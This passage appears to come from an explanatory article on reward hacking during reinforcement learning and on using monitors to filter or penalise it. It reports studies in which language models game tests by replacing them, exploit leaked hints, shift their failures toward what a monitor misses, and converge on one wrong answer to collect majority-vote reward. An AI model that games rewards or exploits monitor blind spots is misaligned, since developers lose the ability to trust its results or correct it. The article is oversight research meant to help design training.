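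In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, deleting flagged attempts gave a similar result to penalising them. Deleting or penalising the attempts a monitor flags can shift a model's failures toward those the monitor doesn't detect. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors in which penalties have this effect, so their results don't show how often it happens in practice.

### When the labels are perfect

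These problems disappeared in one of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments when the researchers used true labels to remove every hack from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the models that never hacked without the fine-tuning. Training on clean data avoided teaching it to hack, which is easier than removing a habit a model already has. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on perfectly filtered transcripts of coding agents, but the model still hacked on roughly 30% of tasks when a prompt told it to, about the same as before training. That comparison used 99 tasks and one training run per method.

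Perfect labels can also fail to prevent hacking. In 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong, so an honest solution would fail it. To generate training data, they prompted the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one. The model wrote such code in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, deleted any remaining hacks, and inspected the dataset by hand.

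They then trained the model on these honest answers. When they kept the original prompt in the training examples, the model hacked less on new problems. When they left out the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, it hacked more than before. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on nothing but hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of it mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Such reasoning responds to an instruction in the original prompt, but when that instruction is removed, the same examples teach the model to think about passing the tests without being told to.

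Sampling ten answers per problem makes a selection effect unlikely to explain much of the result. Such an effect would arise if the filter dropped the problems most likely to lead to hacking, leaving only those where a model can talk about hacking but not do it. But even if the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent answers is honest.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. In every case, changing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

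*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests a perfect filter applied throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass dishonestly by replacing the test. They used true labels to identify every hack and excluded those attempts from the calculation that updates the model. Hacking still took over in 4 of 10 runs.

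The explanation is that an attempt counted as a hack only if it replaced the test, passed the replacement and failed the real test. The filter therefore kept correct solutions that had also replaced the test, and attempts that failed their own replacement test. In an example run that Wong and colleagues show, these two groups made up most of the attempts the filter kept.

The filter can even make replacing the test look like a good strategy. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and replaces the test in eight of them. Two attempts in each half are correct. Of the six wrong attempts with a replaced test, five pass the replacement test and count as hacks. As in the study, an attempt earns 3.5 points if it passes the test that is run and 0.5 if it fails. The table shows each half's average reward under four ways of treating the hacks.

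| Treatment of the five hacks | Test replaced | Test left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| Excluded from training | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Penalty of 3 points | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Penalty of 6 points | −0.6 | 1.25 |

Before filtering, two of eight attempts are correct whether or not the model replaced the test. Excluding the hacks removes five of the six wrong attempts that replaced the test and none of the wrong attempts that left it alone. Two of the three remaining attempts with a replaced test are then correct, compared with two of eight without. The training method favours attempts that score above the average for their problem, so it reinforces replacing the test. When the model later does this on a problem it can't solve, the result is a hack.

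In both experiments, the filter removed the labelled event but left behaviour that tends to accompany it. If half of the honest answers include reasoning about how to pass the tests, half of the kept data will too. To remove that behaviour, the developer has to label and filter it separately, for example by deleting every attempt that changes the test, whether or not the solution is correct.

Wong and colleagues' study was limited to one small model that answered without written reasoning, and to loopholes clear enough to label automatically. Real training tasks may have many kinds of hack that nobody has defined in advance.

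### A filter that improved honest performance

Imperfect filters can still be worth using. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested one on answers that were correct but possibly dishonest. A model could exploit a disguised leak in the prompts for their mathematics and programming tasks, and it could guess the answers to their multiple-choice logic questions.

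Their filter relies on gradients, which show how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It works in four steps:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to five layers of the model and calculate the gradient of each response with respect to them.
2. Compress each gradient into a short vector, which Wang and colleagues call a fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
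4. Inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks, then score every response by its distance from the two centres.

A strong language model did the inspection in place of a human expert.

To test the filter, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the mathematics and programming tasks and stopped before hacking became dominant. They sampled new answers from this partly trained model, kept the correct ones, filtered them, and fine-tuned the model on those that remained. They compared filtering by fingerprint with selecting correct answers at random and with TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the accepted answer. They followed the same procedure for the logic questions.

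| Training after the starting point | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Answers chosen by fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

The mathematics and programming figures count an answer only if it stayed correct when the researchers replaced the leaked hint with a wrong one, while the logic figures are ordinary test accuracy. The fingerprint filter did best on all three, and in programming it was the only selection method that improved on the starting model. However, the filter recovered only part of the loss, since models trained without leaks scored 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on programming.

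The filter also left many hacks in the data. On mathematics, 88% of the answers it kept passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE. On the test problems, about 73% of the starting model's correct answers passed it. If the training problems were similar, filtering with fingerprints cut the share of hacks from about 27% to 12%, while filtering with TRACE hardly changed it.

That 12% is ten times the share that led to widespread hacking in Countdown-Code. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy right after fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether the remaining hacks would cause trouble in further reinforcement learning. The method also needs to be used early, because its detection accuracy fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks. The clustering step tends to divide the data more evenly than that.

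### Filter or penalise

A developer can use a monitor's flags to remove outputs from training or to lower their reward. Removal suits a fixed dataset, because the developer has to check each output only once. Khalifa and colleagues recommend removal whenever accurate labels are affordable, and a penalty during reinforcement learning when they aren't. In their task, a penalty needed only a program that checked whether the model had edited the files in a forbidden way. The largest penalty they tested cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of hacks on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

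Unlike removal, a penalty gives the model a reason to avoid hacking, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on the monitor's errors. Wong and colleagues calculated the average rewards with a 3-point penalty and a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes random errors. A hack earns 0.5 points plus a one-in-ten chance of keeping the other 3, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns an average of about 1.25 after penalties for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more than honest attempts if the monitor's accuracy drops below about 82%.

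Real monitors performed worse than this suggests. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent errors, as it can learn any other way of earning reward, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

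Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but put more pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that drew little or no penalty. When the monitor was a probe of the model's internal activations, penalties shifted the probe's scores for a given text, while removal left them stable. Some runs with removal still ended in hacking.

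Wong and colleagues recommend pairing removal with a low threshold, so that the monitor catches many attempted hacks. This removes a lot of good data too. At a high threshold, one of their probes caught 18% of hacks in a medical chat task and flagged 10% of the other answers. At a lower threshold, it caught 75% and flagged 48%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 outputs were hacks, 9.2% of the outputs kept at the high threshold would be hacks. The lower threshold would reduce that to 5.1% but delete about 430 good outputs.

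In that task, the model was rewarded for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Combining the lower threshold with removal and easier training questions cut the hacking rate by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The same approach achieved little in a biography-writing task. The probe there had detected 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned.

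Ward and colleagues propose a third option, gradient routing. They add two sets of parameters to the model and let flagged outputs update only one of them, which they delete after training. Unflagged outputs update both. The monitor never affects the reward, so satisfying the monitor doesn't earn the model more reward. In Countdown-Code, the final model hacked on 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% at the start, and solved about 16 percentage points more problems in a version where hacking was impossible. The method can fail if the deleted parameters also hold useful skills, or if what they learn from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

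### Keep a separate monitor for evaluation

A monitor that has filtered a model's training data is a poor test of that model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why with a test that passes 90% of aligned models (those that behave as intended) and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and only 100 are aligned. If the test plays no part in training, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains every model to pass, the misaligned ones may learn to pass too, and passing would then leave a model's chance of being aligned at 10%.

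The 50% figure assumes the test works equally well on every model the developer tries, and a commenter on the post objected that alignment methods may succeed or fail together. Rejecting models with the test also filters them, so the 90 misaligned models that pass are the ones it can't detect. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass 81 of the aligned models and 9 of the misaligned ones, raising the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90%.

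*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches a similar conclusion about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It supports using some checks in training but advises developers to decide in advance which ones to keep for evaluation.

Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, by a researcher at Aether Research, describes dozens of training runs in which Qwen3-8B could earn reward by hacking programming tasks. Each run penalised the model using one monitor and measured the effect on the others. Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse at telling hacks from honest answers, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. Training against a strong language-model monitor seemed to improve most of the others.

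The post measures this with d′, the difference between the average scores of hacks and honest answers, divided by their standard deviation. In one run, the d′ of a strong monitor that played no part in training fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The chance that it would score a random hack above a random honest answer fell from 99.6% to 81%. The monitor still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it had also started to rate honest answers as suspicious.

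Sometimes the monitor's scores shift but still separate hacks from honest answers. If hacks used to score around 0.9 and now score around 0.5, while honest answers stay near 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 will miss nearly every hack and one of 0.3 will catch nearly all of them. The post therefore suggests recalibrating reserved monitors after training, which requires labelled outputs from the new model. It also suggests checking these monitors a few times during training, because they tended to degrade gradually. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a reserved monitor gives low scores is training on that monitor. The evidence comes from one model and one task, with few runs of each type.

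Wong and colleagues found a similar problem in three training runs that used one AI judge to penalise the model. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. They suggest that stronger judges or judges with better instructions might have stayed accurate.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. After training models against probes, the researchers fitted new probes to the trained models. These ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, and a dishonest example above an honest one 98% to 99% of the time, close to the results before training. New probes could therefore still find the information, but an old probe with a fixed threshold might not have, and fitting a new one takes fresh labels.

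Before relying on a reserved monitor, a developer can test it on bad outputs that the filtering monitor missed. Suppose both monitors have 80% recall, and an audit has found 20 bad outputs that the filtering monitor passed. If the monitors' errors are independent, the reserved monitor should catch about 16. If it catches only 4, the monitors share most of their misses, and together they detect 84% of bad outputs instead of 96%. An estimate from 20 cases is rough, but the plausible range for the true rate, 6% to 44%, is still far below 80%.

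## Run repeated rounds of filtering and retraining

Developers usually filter and retrain many times. In each round, an overseer decides which outputs to release, people or tests check whether those outputs were good, and the developer trains the next overseer on the results. Each overseer's decisions therefore determine which outputs the next one is trained on.

Suppose an overseer releases a type of output only if it estimates that more than 50% of that type are good. If it estimates 40% for type B, when the true figure is 80%, it blocks every type B output. Nobody finds out how good those outputs are, so the estimate is still 40% after 100 rounds. The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the overseer estimates 60% for type C, when the true figure is 20%, it releases those outputs, and their labels soon bring the estimate down.

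Over many rounds, the overseer corrects judgments that were too lenient but keeps those that were too strict. Suppose 100 types of output are each 80% good, and the first overseer judges each type from ten labelled examples. By chance, about three types will have five or fewer good examples, and the overseer will block them permanently. Later data won't reveal the mistake, because it covers only the released types, and the estimates for those are accurate.

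Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, analyse this problem in a system that saves computing. A cheap model predicts how useful each possible step would be, such as a training prompt or a tool call. An expensive model carries out only the steps that score above a threshold, and the results retrain the cheap model. If e(i) is the probability that the system carries out step i, then

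frequency of i in the training data ∝ frequency of i among all candidates × e(i)

They describe the labels as missing not at random. But if the score alone determines which steps are rejected, and the score is recorded, the labels are missing at random by the definition used earlier. The problem is instead a lack of overlap, because e(i) is zero for every rejected step. Making the gate "softer" doesn't help, because it only adds randomness to the choice among steps above the threshold, and steps below it still have no chance of being selected.

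### Why more of the same data doesn't help

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an extreme example to show how far retraining on accepted cases can go wrong. In the example, every loan applicant would repay. A large group makes up 90% of applicants and a small group 10%. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. Training on labels for everyone would set the number to zero and treat the groups alike. But if the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the small group. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then gives everyone in the large group the lowest score it can, although none of them has ever defaulted.

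The researchers also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants each. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as retraining on the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator did far worse, probably because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of a label.

Worst-case bounds worked better. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that applicants with similar records repay at similar rates, which gave a range for each rejected applicant. By the end, the range averaged about 16% to 24%, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained with every label. But how quickly repayment rates change from one kind of applicant to the next can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. When the researchers estimated this from data, they used a small group accepted at random.

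### Release some rejected outputs at random

Releasing a random 2% of rejected outputs breaks the loop. With 5,000 type B outputs per round, the developer gets 100 labels. About 80% will be good, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so one round is enough to show that type B belongs above the 50% threshold.

Old labels can delay the correction. Suppose the 40% estimate came from 1,000 labels collected before the model improved. Pooling them with the 100 new labels gives 44%, and the pooled estimate needs four rounds of random releases to rise above 50%. The developer should drop the old labels, since they describe a model no longer in use. When combining the new labels with labels from types that the overseer always releases, the developer should count each new label 50 times, as in inverse-probability weighting.

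A 2% rate is too low for rare types of output. A type with 50 outputs per round would yield one label on average, and none in 36% of rounds. The developer can use a higher rate for such types, as long as it records the rate. Wang and colleagues advise setting the rate independently of the overseer's scores. They think the part of their framework most in need of theory is how high the rate must be when the system and its cases keep changing.

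### When release could do harm

In the type B example, 20 of the 100 randomly released outputs are bad. That may be acceptable if the bad ones are clumsy summaries, but not if they are commands that delete customers' files.

One option is to limit the harm in each round. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) does this for decisions about people, capping false positives per round while still accepting some cases that would otherwise be rejected, to learn how they turn out. Suppose a company will tolerate an average of five bad releases per round, and its overseer estimates that 60% of type B outputs are bad. The company can then release eight type B outputs per round, so it needs 13 rounds to collect 100 labels. The same paper describes an earlier scheme that accepts everyone in the opening rounds, which would be hard to justify for an AI agent with access to live systems.

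If the developer can't accept even one bad release, it can draw the same random 100 outputs and send them to experts or run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. This still breaks the loop, because every rejected output has a chance of being labelled.

The labels may be less accurate than real outcomes. If experts misjudge 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, they'll put type B at 74% instead of 80%, which is still high enough to correct the overseer. But if experts reject type B outputs for the same mistaken reason as the overseer, their labels will confirm its error. A sandbox can show whether a program runs, but not what a customer would do with a piece of advice. The developer can check both methods on outputs that the overseer releases anyway, by comparing the labels with what happened later.

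### One tool as filter and grader

A similar loop can run through a whole research field. One example involves Perspective API, a free tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

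The tool too often flags harmless text that is written in African-American English or is about gay and transgender people. Filtering with it removes such text from the training data, so the resulting model handles that dialect and those subjects less well. Grading the model with the same tool can't reveal this loss. The tool also misses much of the hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognize, so that speech stays in the training data, and the tool will tend to miss similar speech in the model's outputs.

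Researchers also used Perspective scores as training labels for new classifiers, then tested them against Perspective. In such a test, a classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them.

Jigsaw retrained the tool without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A developer who compared two rounds of training across such an update could mistake the change in scoring for progress.

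Hartmann and colleagues didn't measure how much the loop amplified the tool's errors. They inferred it from published evidence of the tool's biases and from their survey of how researchers used it. They recommend keeping any measuring tool separate from what it evaluates.

### The case for filtering a corpus repeatedly

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes running a loop like this on purpose. A developer trains a model on a collection of documents and has it score each one against written rules. The developer then deletes the documents that score as too harmful, trains a new model on the rest, and repeats.

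The process has to stop eventually, because each round can only delete documents. At that point, the latest model approves of everything it was trained on, and Young calls the corpus self-consistent. But the proof works for any filter, including one that deletes good documents and keeps harmful ones. Young acknowledges that the proof guarantees self-consistency but not alignment with human values.

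The argument that the corpus gets cleaner assumes that each round removes the same fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, so that the fraction left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. This requires the filter to catch the same share of the documents it missed last time, though it doesn't have to improve.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful documents, 800 obvious and 200 subtle, and each round catches 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. The first round removes 730. After three rounds about 172 are left, nearly all of them subtle, whereas a constant removal rate of 73% would have left about 20. Young expects returns to diminish but argues that a second round can still be worthwhile. If the first round catches 80% and the second catches half of the rest, the two remove 90%.

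Young also gives a limit on how much useful material the process can lose, but that limit holds only if the filter never deletes a harmless document. If the filter deletes 2% of the remaining harmless documents in each round, ten rounds will delete about 18% of the original set.

Later models may become better or worse at filtering. A model trained on clean text might recognise harmful text more easily because such text is so unusual, or less easily because the model has seen so little of it. Young reports no experiments that would settle this.

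One advantage of this proposal is that people can read documents, which is much easier than interpreting a model's internal workings. Young suggests having reviewers read a random sample of the final corpus. They should also sample the deleted documents, because anything the filter removed by mistake won't be in the final corpus.

### When an imperfect filter prevents collapse

Training on generated text has its own risk, called model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from their own or other models' outputs. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a filter must be to prevent it. In their simplified two-class problem, a share p of the generated labels is wrong. The filter keeps each right label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the new model is perfectly accurate if p is below

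p* = φ / (φ + ψ)

and wrong about everything if p is above it. At p*, exactly half of the kept labels are wrong. Without a filter, p* is 50%. A filter that keeps 95% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 90%, so even a very poor generator can produce useful training data.

Feng and colleagues tested retraining on filtered answers, using a model that calculated properties of small matrices and was right about 20% of the time. New models trained on its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. A filter that kept every right answer had to reject only about half of the wrong ones for the new model to beat the original.

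An overall p* can hide a problem with one kind of question. If the filter passes every answer to that kind, and the generator gets most of them wrong, the new model will learn the wrong answers even if the filter works well on other kinds.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of retraining with a fixed verifier. For linear regression, they prove that the model's estimate converges to the verifier's best guess, as long as the amount of data keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's best guess is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the model's distance from 11, its estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would expect further rounds to be harmless. A stricter verifier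 makes the estimate approach 11 faster, but it still converges to 11.

In the experiments, models improved at first when trained on filtered data, then levelled off. A model that drew handwritten digits started with 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a strong verifier rated most realistic. It finished with a score of 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or worse images. Even the strong verifier limited variety by rejecting too many of the kinds of digit that were hard for the model to draw. In a test on news summaries, quality rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds.

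The successful verifiers had information that the generator lacked. One had learned from 60,000 real images, and the other compared each summary with one written by a person. In Young's proposal, each new filter learns from documents that earlier filters approved, so the written rules are the only outside information that could correct a mistake the filters share.

### Whether agreement is evidence of quality

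A filter's approval is strong evidence that an output is good only if the filter approves good outputs much more often than bad ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and a filter approves 95% of the right ones. If it approves 10% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 96% chance of being right. If the filter is a copy of the model and approves 80% of the wrong ones, it agrees with the model on most answers, but its approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only 73%.

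A model's own preference can be a poor guide to which of its answers are right. When Feng and colleagues' matrix model produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time. In another of their tests, Llama-2 improved after training on the news summaries it had rated most probable. They attribute this to the wider range of articles in the selected data, which the original model hadn't trained on. A stronger model isn't automatically a better filter. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selection by Llama-3 did about as well as random choice.

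A separate judge isn't necessarily independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

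Repeated training can make a model's agreement with itself useless as a sign of correctness. Some developers reward a model for matching the majority of its own answers, which requires no labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this worked at first, but then the reward jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from late in such a run. The model worked out the correct answer to a chemistry problem, 68.4 grams, and then gave its final answer as 0. All its attempts gave this final answer, so they all earned the full reward.

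*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers the explanation that a change that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for one number, earns reward on all problems at once, while learning to solve a particular problem earns reward only on that problem. This fits earlier evidence, cited in the paper, that such training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

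Majority voting can still be useful for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when it can replace verification, and whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of problems. Errors that don't share one can partly cancel out. The paper describes the evidence on when label-free training works as unsettled. A developer can detect a collapse by comparing the vote-based reward with true accuracy, but that requires some true labels.

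### Choose among candidate overseers

Each round usually produces several candidate overseers, and the developer keeps the one with the best validation score. On average, that score overstates its true performance, an effect called the winner's curse, because the top-scoring candidate is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true recall of 80%, and the developer tests them on 100 bad outputs. Each measured recall has a standard error of 4 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 87%. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias remains even when nobody has trained on the test data and each model is tested only once.

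Usually some candidates really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. On fresh test data, the winner's score is too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For 20 candidates, κ is 1.87. If true recall has a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement error one of 4, then σ is 5 and h² is 0.36. The winner will score about 9.3 points above the average candidate but really be only 3.4 points better.

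Replacing the current overseer whenever a new one scores higher makes things worse. Suppose a candidate is really 4 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 4 points. It will still score higher 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear about 2 points better on average. A better candidate may also seem worse if the current overseer was chosen using the same validation set, because the current overseer's score is already inflated.

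*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this rule fails for ordinary classifiers. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates the rule accepted brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% when the measured gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

Sunaryono's alternative divides the validation data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, rotating the parts so that each is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious lower estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. This cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. But it can't correct a biased validation set, because if the current overseer selected the data, all three parts will have the same gaps.

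### A procedure for each round

1. **Freeze the overseer.** Fix its version, threshold and instructions before the round starts, along with the audit rates.
2. **Log every output.** Store rejected outputs as well as released ones, with the overseer's score, its decision and the probability that the output would get a true label.
3. **Draw a random audit.** Sample both released and rejected outputs, at higher rates for rare types. Use experts or a sandbox for anything too dangerous to release, and hide the overseer's verdict from reviewers.
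4. **Train and choose the next overseer.** Weight each label by 1 divided by its logged probability. Judge candidates on labels that played no part in training or choosing them, and keep the current overseer unless the gain exceeds a margin set in advance.
5. **Recalibrate on fresh data.** Once the generator has been retrained, draw a new random sample of its outputs, label it, and use part of it to set the threshold and the rest to measure recall and false alarms.

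Training, choosing and calibration all require fresh labels, so the audit has to be larger than it would be for any one of them. If the developer uses half of the 100 type B labels to train the next overseer, the margin of error with the remaining 50 is 11 points, compared with 8 for all 100. Labels from earlier rounds can supplement the training data, but they can't show how the new overseer performs on the new generator's outputs.
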